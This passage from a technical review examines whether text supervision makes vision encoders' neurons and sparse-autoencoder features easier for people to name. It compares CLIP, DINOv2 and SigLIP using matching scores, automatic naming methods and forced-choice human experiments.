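where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average for the attribute that the edit adds and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average for the one it removes. If the first group switches on in 30 of 100 pairs and off in 5, and the second switches off in 40 and on in 10, the score is 0.25 − (−0.30) = 0.55. The highest possible score is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects.

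The two encoders differ mainly in how this score changes as the dictionary grows. For birds, with groups of features:

| SAE type | Higher best matching score | TAPAScore in CLIP | TAPAScore in DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | DINOv2, slightly | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Peaks at 256–512, then falls less steeply |
| JumpReLU | DINOv2, slightly | Roughly stable | Peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately |
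| BatchTopK | CLIP | Rises and falls with the matching score | Fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | CLIP | Rises and falls with the matching score | Highest with the largest dictionaries |

On COCO, CLIP's TAPAScore fell clearly with the largest BatchTopK and TopK dictionaries, while DINOv2's fell only mildly. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the encoder affects how much a large dictionary harms the features' response to edits. They don't rank the encoders by this score, and any ranking would depend on the dictionary size.

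The edits also make DINOv2's slight lead in matching birds less convincing. That lead comes from TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, whose matching scores for DINOv2 were highest with 2,048 and 4,096 features. But the matched groups responded best to edits when the SAEs had only 256 to 512 features. Some of the extra matches in the large dictionaries probably depend on things that tend to accompany an attribute, such as the species, rather than on the attribute itself.

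The features weren't perfectly selective either. Klotz and colleagues also measured how often groups switched on or off for attributes that the edit should have left unchanged. The average was 12% on COCO and 21% on birds. They consider this low, but the bird figure suggests that many bird attributes share features or that the edits changed more than they should have.

### Scores for untrained SAEs

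Klotz and colleagues used the same two collections to test whether MS and other scores distinguish a trained SAE from a meaningless one. They compared trained SAEs with a TopK SAE that still had its random initial weights, and with random activations. The matching scores fell clearly in both conditions, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. But the average MS hardly changed on either birds or COCO.

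An average MS can therefore be fairly high even if the SAE has learned nothing. Comparing encoders by their average MS is risky unless researchers also report an untrained SAE's score on the same encoder. Klotz and colleagues ran this check only on CLIP, and they acknowledge that MS was not designed to judge a whole dictionary. MS can still rank individual features well, as it did in Pach and colleagues' test with people.

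The choice of photographs may also affect the scores. With DINOv2 as the reference encoder, Pach and colleagues' SAE features scored far above the random level on ImageNet. ImageNet's categories differ a great deal, so photographs from one category are much more alike than randomly chosen ones. CUB contains only birds, so even randomly chosen photographs are fairly alike. In COCO, two scenes that both contain an umbrella may have little else in common. Both make it harder for a good feature to score far above a random one.

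### A larger CLIP and a smaller DINOv2

The CLIP encoder in this study is a ViT-L/14, with roughly 300 million weights and 1,024 coordinates per vector. The DINOv2 encoder is a ViT-S/14, with about 22 million weights and 384 coordinates. The results of Bau and colleagues suggest that larger networks tend to have more detectors, so size alone could have given CLIP an advantage. Yet CLIP is not clearly ahead, which suggests that training with text does not make a large difference to how well features match objects and visible attributes.

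Because the encoders differ in width, the same dictionary size is also a different multiple of each encoder's width. An SAE with 512 features is half as wide as CLIP's vectors but a third wider than DINOv2's. The largest dictionary is four times as wide as CLIP's vectors and almost eleven times as wide as DINOv2's. Differences in how the encoders' scores change with dictionary size may therefore come partly from these different ratios. One could plot the scores against the ratio of dictionary size to width, or use a ViT-L/14 for both encoders, since DINOv2 also comes in that size.

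The bird results have another weakness. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with larger dictionaries reconstructed new bird photographs worse, which Klotz and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. DINOv2's best matching scores were below CLIP's only with these two types of SAE. SAEs trained on a larger and more varied set of images might give a different result.

### Concepts missing from the list

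A feature can only match a concept that people have labelled. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron gets a poor score if it responds to an understandable concept missing from Broden. The number of detectors therefore measures agreement with one vocabulary, and the choice of vocabulary can favour one encoder over another.

*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters according to an encoder's vectors, then trained a linear model to predict each photograph's cluster from a list of the concepts in it. The better the prediction, the more closely the clusters follow human concepts. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, a label-supervised ViT-B/16 scored 94.4, while DINO scored 81.5 with the same architecture. At least part of this lead comes from the concept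 list, which included the 1,000 ImageNet categories that the label-supervised encoder had been trained to predict.

Laina and colleagues also show that a list of labels that is too short can miss distinctions an encoder makes, even ones people can easily name. Two clusters from a self-supervised encoder both matched the ImageNet category "French horn", and the ImageNet labels couldn't explain how they differed. After adding labels for people and their faces and hands, the researchers found that the difference was that some pictures showed a person with the horn.

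A list of concepts can also be too specific. For "orange upperparts" in CUB, Klotz and colleagues looked at the four photographs that most activated the matched group in one SAE. All four birds had orange plumage, but three had it on the underside, so those photographs counted as errors. "Orange plumage" would have been a good name for what the group responds to, and an SAE with such features scores lower only because CUB's labels distinguish the upper side from the lower.

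These lists also leave out the concepts for which text should matter most. Broden, CUB and COCO label things visible in the picture, and none of them labels pictures by country or event. CLIP's Brazil feature therefore has no proper match among their concepts, and its accident feature might at best count as a poor car detector. DINOv2's features for motion blur and lighting have the same problem. The similar results on COCO are therefore weak evidence about whether text gives an encoder more abstract features that people can name. They are evidence against text giving a large advantage on ordinary objects, which an encoder can also learn from labels and repeated visual patterns.

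Klotz and colleagues suggest using vision-language models to generate longer lists of attributes. These lists would cover many more concepts, but vision-language models learn from captions, as CLIP does. Their lists may therefore favour CLIP by including many things that captions mention and few things like blur.

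## Naming neurons and features automatically

A program that names features takes ordinary photographs, without concept labels, and returns a short description of what activates each neuron or SAE feature. This is close to what nameability means. However, most of these programs use CLIP to connect pictures with words, so if CLIP or a closely related model is also one of the encoders under study, the comparison may favour it.

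### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng designed *CLIP-Dissect* to work on any vision encoder. The user supplies the encoder, a set of probing images and a word list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.

1. CLIP's image encoder turns each probing image into a vector $I_i$, and its text encoder turns each word into a vector $T_j$. The program stores their inner products in a matrix, $P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$, with a row for each image and a column for each word.
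2. The program runs the same images through the encoder under study and records how active the neuron is on each. If the neuron has a value at every position in the image, the program takes the average.
3. It compares the neuron's activations with each column of the matrix and picks the word that fits best.

The choice of measure in the third step matters a good deal. Cosine similarity performs poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. A better measure starts from the set $B$ of images that activate the neuron most, and scores each word $t$ by

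$$\text{score}(t)=\log\prod_{x\in B}p(t\mid x)-\lambda\log p(t).$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the word's probability for image $x$ according to CLIP, $p(t)$ is its probability over all the images, and λ controls the penalty for words that fit almost anything. Suppose $B$ contains a tabby cat and a zebra. With λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of the last column below.

| Word | Probability for the cat | Probability for the zebra | Product | Overall probability | Product ÷ overall |
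|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photo | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| cat | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.02 | 0.075 |
| stripes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |

"Stripes" scores highest because it fits both images and few others. The final version of the method, SoftWPMI, gives each image a probability of belonging to $B$ instead of using a strict cut-off.

To test the names, Oikarinen and Weng applied the method to the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for one category and so has a correct name. They used a sentence encoder unrelated to CLIP to measure how close each chosen name was to the correct one. The average similarity was 0.53 for their method, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN, another naming program. Neurons in earlier layers have no correct name. In a check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the names were a good match for 65.5%.

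MILAN (2022) uses a model trained on people's descriptions of the images that most activate various neurons, instead of relying on CLIP. The model writes such descriptions for new neurons. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed a competing method, found its descriptions sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. MILAN may also describe some encoders better than others, because the neurons in its training data came from networks trained on ImageNet and Places365.

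### Neurons and pairs of neurons in self-supervised encoders

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, named neurons in the final layers of self-supervised and label-supervised encoders. Their program, FALCON, crops each strongly activating ImageNet picture to the region that activates the neuron. It then uses CLIP to find the five best-fitting captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. A word's score for one picture is the highest similarity between the picture and any of its five captions that contain the word, or zero if none do. FALCON averages these scores over the pictures and keeps the words with the highest averages.

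FALCON also looks for pictures that are similar according to the encoder's other neurons but hardly activate the neuron under study, and discards any words that also fit them. For example, one neuron in SimCLR, a self-supervised encoder, responded to komondors, dogs with corded white coats. The similar pictures also showed white dogs, so FALCON dropped "white" and "dog" and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". People on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 84% of FALCON's words relevant. For 115 neurons, people preferred its words to those of MILAN and Network Dissection 86% of the time.

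Kalibhat and colleagues report that individual neurons explain less than 20% of the representation in both kinds of encoder. This figure is roughly the share of neurons that exceed a high activation threshold on more than ten pictures, not the share that people could name, and some of the neurons it includes have no apparent concept. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates naming methods, also points out that FALCON covers only a restricted set of "explainable neurons".

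Pairs of neurons were often easier to name than single neurons. One DINO neuron was active on rockets and morel mushrooms, and another on fly agaric mushrooms and coral. The pictures that strongly activated both showed only morels. Pictures that activated the second neuron and a third showed coral reefs. This fits the superposition hypothesis, and suggests that a low score for DINO's single neurons is weak evidence that its concepts lack names. Kalibhat and colleagues left CLIP and other vision-language models to future work, so their results can't show whether CLIP's neurons are easier to name.

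### How CLIP's names can favour CLIP

Suppose researchers use CLIP-Dissect to name a direction in CLIP's own output space. If the direction is the same as the text vector for "stripes", its activations on the probing images are identical to the "stripes" column of CLIP's image-text similarity matrix, and CLIP-Dissect will very likely choose that word. A feature in DINOv2 is unlikely to match any column so closely, even if people would easily agree that it represents stripes.

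The program can also fail on a feature that people find easy to name. For example, a DINOv2 feature might be active only on blurred photographs. If CLIP's similarity to "blurred" is hardly higher for blurred photographs than for sharp ones, that word gets a low score, and another word, perhaps "road", may score highest because several of the photographs happen to show roads. Anyone who checked the name against the images would think the feature uninterpretable, although the problem is that CLIP doesn't recognise blur well enough.

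CLIP can also influence which features count as interpretable. FALCON accepts a group of neurons only if the pictures that activate it have a high average similarity in CLIP's space. A group that responds to motion blur might fail this test and never receive a name. The same bias could arise when researchers use CLIP to score human-written descriptions.

The test on the classifier's last layer shows that CLIP can name features in other encoders reasonably well. But captions tend to mention ImageNet categories, so the bias could be larger for textures or lighting. Researchers could estimate it by naming the same CLIP and DINOv2 features with two programs, only one of which uses CLIP. If CLIP's lead were smaller with the program that doesn't use CLIP, the naming method would explain part of the lead. None of the studies described here has tried this.

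### Comparing directions with words

CLIP would have another advantage even if the naming program were perfectly fair. Its text encoder places words in the same space as images, so researchers can find the words closest to a direction in that space without any probing images. They can't do this with DINOv2's directions, whatever those represent, because DINOv2 has no text encoder.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) used this access to describe CLIP's attention heads. The method, TextSpan, starts with a head's outputs on many images and a long list of descriptions. It picks the description along which the outputs vary most, removes that direction from the data, and repeats. One head's descriptions are mostly colours, and another's are places, such as Thailand and the Netherlands.

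Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and had ChatGPT give each head a label. They checked by hand how often at least three of a head's descriptions matched its label. In the best model, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, 56% of heads met this standard, compared with 15% in the worst, a ViT-B/32 trained on different data. All six models learned from text, so model size and training data can make a large difference even when the kind of supervision is the same. Someone comparing one CLIP model with one DINOv2 model could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of text supervision.

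To find out whether other encoders lack nameable concepts or only lack a text encoder, one can give them access to CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, did this with a linear map. For an encoder $f$ and CLIP's image encoder $E$, they used ImageNet photographs to find

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\lVert Wf(x)+b-E(x)\rVert^2 .$$

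The map converts the encoder's vector for an image into a prediction of CLIP's vector for the same image. Any text vector $T$ then has a counterpart in the original encoder's space, because

$$T\cdot\big(Wf(x)+b\big)=(W^{\top}T)\cdot f(x)+T\cdot b .$$

The map associates the text with the direction $W^{\top}T$. The encoder doesn't change, and users can look up new words without further training.

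Moayeri and colleagues applied this to label-supervised encoders and to self-supervised ones such as DINO and MoCo, all trained only on ImageNet. They compared each mapped image with the text vectors for a set of category names and chose the category with the closest vector. Self-supervised vision transformers were right 85% of the time on a task with 17 categories, compared with about 6% for guessing. The encoders had about a third as many weights as the CLIP model and had trained on roughly 0.3% as many images.

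The map could have supplied some of this ability, since it was trained on CLIP's vectors. But it is only one linear layer, so it can recombine what the encoder already represents but can't learn to recognise anything new from pixels. In a related test, Moayeri and colleagues mapped three encoders into SimCLR's space and found that photographs from about a third of the ImageNet categories were enough to train a map that worked on all the categories. Researchers can put CLIP's directions into words more easily than those of other encoders, but much of that difference therefore probably comes from CLIP's built-in link to text rather than from what the encoders represent.

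The results on simpler concepts are mixed. Most encoders did little better than chance at recognising digits, and even CLIP did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that digits help little in understanding ImageNet photographs, so the encoders may never have learned to tell them apart. But the map was also trained on those photographs, so it may have failed to translate what the encoders do represent. Most of the encoders did better than CLIP on colours, which hints that CLIP could be unreliable for identifying colour features, but the colour test had only 11 images, one plain patch for each colour.

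They also translated in the other direction, mapping the vectors that three classifiers use to recognise ImageNet categories into CLIP's space and having a language model produce one word for each. People judged the word relevant to the category's images for 95% of the vectors from a ResNet-50, 94% from a label-supervised transformer and 92% from DINO. The DINO result is limited evidence about self-supervision, because its category vectors came from a classifier that learned from labels.

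These tests don't show that an encoder has a separate feature for each concept, since the direction $W^{\top}T$ may combine hundreds of coordinates or dozens of SAE features. To compare features, researchers could map each direction in a DINOv2 SAE's dictionary into CLIP's space and see how well the best word fits, then do the same for a CLIP SAE. But this would bring back the circularity, since the map keeps only what helps predict CLIP's vectors. A feature with no counterpart in CLIP would get a poor name or none.

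Researchers still use such maps. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses one to describe the features behind a classifier's decisions, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) learns maps in both directions. The second paper also notes that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate cones. Even a perfectly mapped image may therefore not be very close to any text, so a word's similarity to the image is more informative when compared with other words' similarities than on its own.

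### Adding a feature to a blank image

Instead of asking CLIP which words fit a feature's images, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied how the feature affects a language model. They used vision-language models, in which a language model receives the output of an image encoder and can answer questions about a picture. The program gives the encoder a plain white image and adds one SAE feature's direction to the activations at every position:

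$$x_p \leftarrow x_p+\alpha\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the intervention. It then asks the language model to describe what it sees. If the feature stands for water, the model should describe water even though the image is blank.

They tested this on the encoders of Gemma 3, which uses a version of SigLIP, and InternVL3. For comparison, they showed the language model the five images that most activate each feature, with the active regions highlighted. To score a name, they had an image generator draw pictures of it and measured how often a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, the rate was 68% with steering alone, 79% with the top images and 84% with both. Random directions gave much worse results, so the names depend on the feature.

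Steering was less accurate on its own, but it avoided a common mistake of the top-image method. When a feature is active on branches and its top images all show birds sitting on them, the language model may name the feature after the bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' names differed most in how well they predicted the active area. In InternVL3, the top-image method gave an animal name to 125 features that steering identified as background. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced that number to 19.

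The method also found features in SigLIP that earlier work on universal SAEs had described as unique to DINOv2. One was active on long views with converging lines. For another, steering produced the description of a blurred background that creates a sense of depth. Ferrando and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it is a reason to be cautious about one-way searches. It also suggests that an encoder trained on captions can have a feature for blur even if captions seldom mention it.

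Steering avoids the circularity in the naming step, although one of the study's four evaluation scores still uses CLIP. It still gives SigLIP in Gemma 3 an advantage in access over DINOv2 on its own, because it requires a language model that can already use the encoder's output. Researchers could attach the same language model to both encoders and train the connections on the same captioned images, but SigLIP might still be easier to connect because its own training already related images to text. Ferrando and colleagues obtained names that passed their quality thresholds for about 5,000 of the 7,690 active features in Gemma 3's encoder. There is no comparable figure for DINOv2.

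### Predicting activations from a description

Chiaburu and colleagues compared all three kinds of encoder by scoring how well a description predicts a feature's activations. They adapted the score from research on language models.

1. They train an SAE on an encoder's patch vectors.
2. A program cuts each image into a grid of 4 × 4 cells, and LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describes the textures, shapes and colours in each cell.
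3. For each feature, the program selects the ten images with the highest average activation. A language model receives the cell descriptions for five of them, with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence explanation.
4. The same language model then receives this explanation and the cell descriptions for the other five images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 cells.
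5. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_j$ and the actual ones $a_j$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j(a_j-\bar a)(\hat a_j-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_j(a_j-\bar a)^2\,\sum_j(\hat a_j-\bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

The explanation for one DINOv2 feature was green vegetation, particularly the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. In four of the feature's cells, the actual activations were 5, 5, 1 and 2, and the predictions were 9, 8, 0 and 0. These predictions are far off in size, but their correlation with the actual activations is 0.98 because the score measures only whether the two rise and fall together. Over all 160 cells, the correlation was 0.76.

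When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the cell descriptions, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01. This shows that the language model was not succeeding by guessing typical patterns of activation. DINOv2's own neurons scored 0.28, compared with 0.35 for the SAE, so the SAE's features were somewhat easier to describe.

They also compared the language model with people. Participants saw the activations for two DINOv2 features printed on example images, described what each feature responded to, and predicted its activations on new images. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave descriptions specific enough to use. Across 14 images, the correlation between the people's scores and the language model's was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model predicted better than people on average, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for one feature and 0.88 against 0.63 for the other.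 But these features responded to branches and water, which most participants could name. They didn't test whether the score distinguishes nameable features from meaningless ones or works equally well for SigLIP.

The description score did not correlate with MS, but Chiaburu and colleagues used the older formula for MS, which gives rare features a score near zero. This weakens the evidence that nameability and likeness are unrelated. The matching-pursuit SAEs, which have the fewest active features, had the lowest MS for every encoder and image collection, as expected from this formula.

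### A ranking that depends on the SAE

The averages over the three image collections (birds, 100 ImageNet categories and the objects in Caltech 101) give no consistent winner.

| SAE type | Share of features active on a patch | SigLIP | DINOv2 | Label-supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

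The language-supervised encoder ranks first on all three image collections with ReLU SAEs and last on all three with matching-pursuit SAEs, although on birds it is less than 0.01 from the nearest encoder in both cases. Whether text supervision appears to make features easier to name therefore depends on the type of SAE. The choice of SAE also matters more than the choice of encoder. DINOv2's average ranges from 0.10 to 0.39 depending on the SAE, while the largest gap between encoders with the same type of SAE is 0.15.

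The matching-pursuit results arguably deserve more weight, because the ReLU SAEs are hardly sparse. But SigLIP's last place depends partly on how one treats features without a score. The score is a correlation, which is undefined if the activations don't vary. This happened here when both the actual and the predicted activations were zero in every cell. Chiaburu and colleagues left out these features, which with matching pursuit were 81 of SigLIP's 600 features, 22 of the ViT's and none of DINOv2's.

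All three encoders would score 0.39 if these features were counted as perfect predictions. Counting them as failures would lower SigLIP to 0.25 and the ViT to 0.35. Neither treatment is quite right, since a prediction of zero everywhere was correct but is little evidence of whether the explanation is good. The ranking of the encoders is therefore uncertain even for this one type of SAE.

The DINOv2 model also has only 384 coordinates per patch, while the other two have 768, but every SAE had 12,288 features. DINOv2's dictionary was therefore 32 times as wide as its vectors, compared with 16 times for the others, which may have helped it separate concepts. The scores cover only the 200 or so features in each SAE that were most active on average. Rarer features, which might include more specific concepts, could give a different result.

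The descriptions may also favour some encoders. LLaVA 1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, so anything that CLIP represents poorly may be missing from the text given to the language model. But the instruction to describe textures, shapes and colours leaves out many of the concepts for which text should help most. A description of one-sixteenth of a picture might mention green and yellow cloth or crumpled metal, but it would seldom mention Brazil or an accident. The language model would then have trouble naming a feature for either concept, even if the feature responded to it consistently. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer vision-language models could do both steps directly from the images. Given whole images, these models would be more likely to recognise such concepts, though most of them also learned from captions.

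## Tests in which people choose which image activates a neuron

Automatically generated names for neurons depend partly on the program that writes them. People can show that they understand a neuron without naming it, by predicting which of two new images activates it more. The largest study of this kind was designed to test whether larger models are easier to interpret, but its results are also relevant to the effect of text because it includes two CLIP models and two classifiers with the same architectures.

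### The forced-choice task

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a task devised by Judy Borowski and colleagues. The right side of the screen shows nine images that activate a neuron very strongly, and the left side shows nine that activate it very weakly or make its value strongly negative. Two new images, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, appear between them, and the participant picks the one that goes with the images on the right. The neuron's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

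Participants can do the task without naming what the neuron responds to, and the neuron doesn't strictly have to be monosemantic. If the nine images show both phones and rulers, a participant can still match a new picture of a ruler to some of them.

For each model, at least 63 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed 40 trials each, which gave 30 answers for each of 84 neurons (later papers report 80). The researchers chose each neuron by picking a layer at random and then a neuron within it. In vision transformers they used only the feed-forward layers, where Ghiasi and colleagues had found recognisable pictures. The study covered 767 neurons in nine models, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

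People chose the correct image about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (Inception v1), the old classifier that Goh and colleagues had contrasted with CLIP.

Zimmermann and colleagues also replaced the 18 real images with feature visualisations, which helped people less for every model tested. They excluded vision transformers from this part because they distrusted Ghiasi and colleagues' method. They thought one of its steps added so much noise that the method was in effect a random search for images, but without this step the results were unintelligible. This is a reason to rely more on the real images than on the synthetic ones for CLIP's "morbidity" and "music" neurons.

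### CLIP and classifiers of the same design

The nine models included a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet labels, as well as CLIP versions of both. Neither architecture showed a clear advantage for training with text. But the study was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which the researchers considered the smallest that matter in practice, so it could easily have missed an effect of three or four points.

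The training images also differed. Zimmermann and colleagues say the classifiers learned from a million ImageNet images and the CLIP models from 400 million captioned images from LAION. They also cite Radford and colleagues for the CLIP ResNet-50, so that model may be OpenAI's original, which learned from a different set of 400 million captioned images. Either way, the CLIP models had about 300 times as many images as the classifiers. If text made neurons easier to understand and the more varied images made them harder to understand, the two effects could cancel out.

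Although the averages are similar, the later layers of both CLIP models were clearly easier to understand than the early ones, while the two classifiers showed a much weaker trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a very large collection may make later layers easier to understand and early layers harder. Text could have the same effect, since captions describe the kind of content that later layers usually represent. Most studies of SAE features use late layers, so a comparison limited to those layers might favour CLIP more than these averages do.

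For the ResNet-50 pair, the researchers also made the task harder by keeping the same 18 reference images but having participants choose between images with less extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply for both models even when the new images came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. About 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images activate a neuron more strongly than a 99th-percentile image does, so participants had understood only a very small part of what the neuron responds to. Similarly, the images that activated CLIP's "East Africa" neuron most strongly had different subjects from those that activated it moderately.

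### Replacing people with a similarity score

These experiments cost around $12,000, mostly in payments to participants, so testing every neuron in a model this way is impractical. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the participants with a program that picked whichever new image was more similar to one of the nine strongly activating images. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 but less well in later ones.

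Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, published in 2024, used a better measure of similarity, DreamSim. It combines several vision encoders, some of them pretrained in the same way as CLIP, and its developers adjusted it to match people's judgments of which images look alike. Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating images and $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and the images in $E$. If $q^+$ is the right answer and $q^-$ the wrong one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

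$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\big(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\big)-\big(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\big)\big]\Big),$$

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α controls how confident the program is. Suppose the right image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the wrong image has 0.35 and 0.45. The bracket is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and with α = 6 the probability is 0.92. The neuron's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such trials.

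The score's correlation with the earlier human data was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual neurons, where random variation in people's answers would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to select the neurons in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 that should be easiest and hardest to understand. When 236 new participants did the task, the high-scoring neurons were much easier than randomly chosen ones, and the low-scoring neurons were harder.

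Because scoring required no paid participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. Most of the variation between models came from their least interpretable neurons.

The paper doesn't group the models by type of supervision, but its charts show where the original nine fall. The table lists how the models in the two pairs rank among those nine, with 1 as the most interpretable.

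| Ranking by | ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Average score, less extreme new images | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Score of the worst neurons (5th percentile) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

CLIP is ahead in two of the three rankings for the ResNet-50 and behind in all three for the vision transformer. If training with text had a large effect on how well people can understand neurons, the effect would probably go in the same direction for both architectures. These rankings are therefore evidence against a large effect, although the difference in training images could be hiding one.

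The other models provide little evidence about self-supervision. Their list includes some that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, but neither DINO nor DINOv2. All 835 models also had at least some training on ImageNet, either from the start or as a final step after learning from other data, so even those that began with captions or with images alone had learned from labels before the researchers scored them. The list also includes ViT-B/16 models that began with CLIP training and others that began with labels from a larger version of ImageNet. Comparing their scores would improve on the original pairs, because at least the architecture and the final training step would be similar.

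A high score also doesn't mean that a neuron represents anything a person would call a concept. A ResNet-50 scored well above chance before any training, when its neurons responded mostly to colour. Its score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that simple detectors for colours and shapes gave way to more complex ones. If so, an encoder could score lower because its neurons respond to more abstract subjects, which training with text is supposed to encourage.

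### Right answers for the wrong reason

The nine weakly activating images can reveal the answer. If they all show corn and one of the new images also shows corn, the participant can pick the other without knowing what activates the neuron.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps in a control experiment for their 2026 study. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Although participants should then have been guessing, they were right 60.0% of the time for the ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for the ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%).

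In the earlier human study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline from its score, which puts the ViT-B/32 ahead.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the largest possible | 57.5% | 56.9% |

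(They give the second difference as 27, perhaps because they started from an unrounded score.)

I would not conclude from this that the vision transformer is easier to understand. Subtraction puts a model with a high baseline at a disadvantage, since the ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and the ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. Suppose instead that people understand a neuron in some share $r$ of trials and always answer correctly in those, and that in the rest they do as well as they did with uninformative images. If $b$ is the baseline, the score is $r+(1-r)b$, so

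$$r=\frac{\text{score}-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives the last row of the table, where the two models are practically equal. The 3.4-point gap after subtraction is also within the margin of error, which is about four points if each published score is uncertain by about two points, as the baselines are. The control experiment shows that the original three-point lead means little, but it doesn't establish that the other model is better.

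Nobody has measured these baselines for the CLIP models. Suppose that the ViT-B/32 classifier and its CLIP version both scored 80%, which would put the classifier 26.4 points above its baseline. CLIP would trail the classifier if its own baseline were 60%, at 20 points above, but lead if it were 50%, at 30 points above. Both values are plausible, given that the baselines of two classifiers differ by more than six points. CLIP's baseline could well be higher than the classifier's, because Liu and colleagues found that CLIP groups images by object type. Its weakly activating images might therefore more often belong to a single category that participants can rule out.

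The automated score has the same weakness, because it also rises when the wrong image resembles the weakly activating ones. If both new images in the example above were equally similar to the nine images in $E^+$, the probability of a correct choice would still be 0.71. But researchers could easily measure the baseline for both CLIP models and the other 833, without recruiting anyone, by putting images from the middle of the range into $E^+$ and recomputing the score.

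### Neurons that mix concepts to different degrees

Even with the right baselines, testing neurons could give a misleading comparison of encoders. Suppose people choose the right image 90% of the time for neurons that respond to one concept and 70% of the time for neurons that mix several. An encoder with 60% single-concept neurons would score 82%, and one with 30% would score 76%. Both might represent equally recognisable concepts, with the second spreading them over more neurons because of superposition.

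Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, found some evidence of this in two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and the older VGG16. They chose 80 neurons from each and looked for a clearer direction to pair with each neuron. They took the 300 images that activate the neuron most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions. Like an SAE, this method rewrites activations as sums of dictionary directions, but it allows no negative numbers. They paired the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. Participants then did the forced-choice task for either neurons or directions.

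In the first of three experiments, the researchers noticed that participants could answer by ruling out a category. For the other two, they therefore chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

| Model | Categories matched | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
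| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

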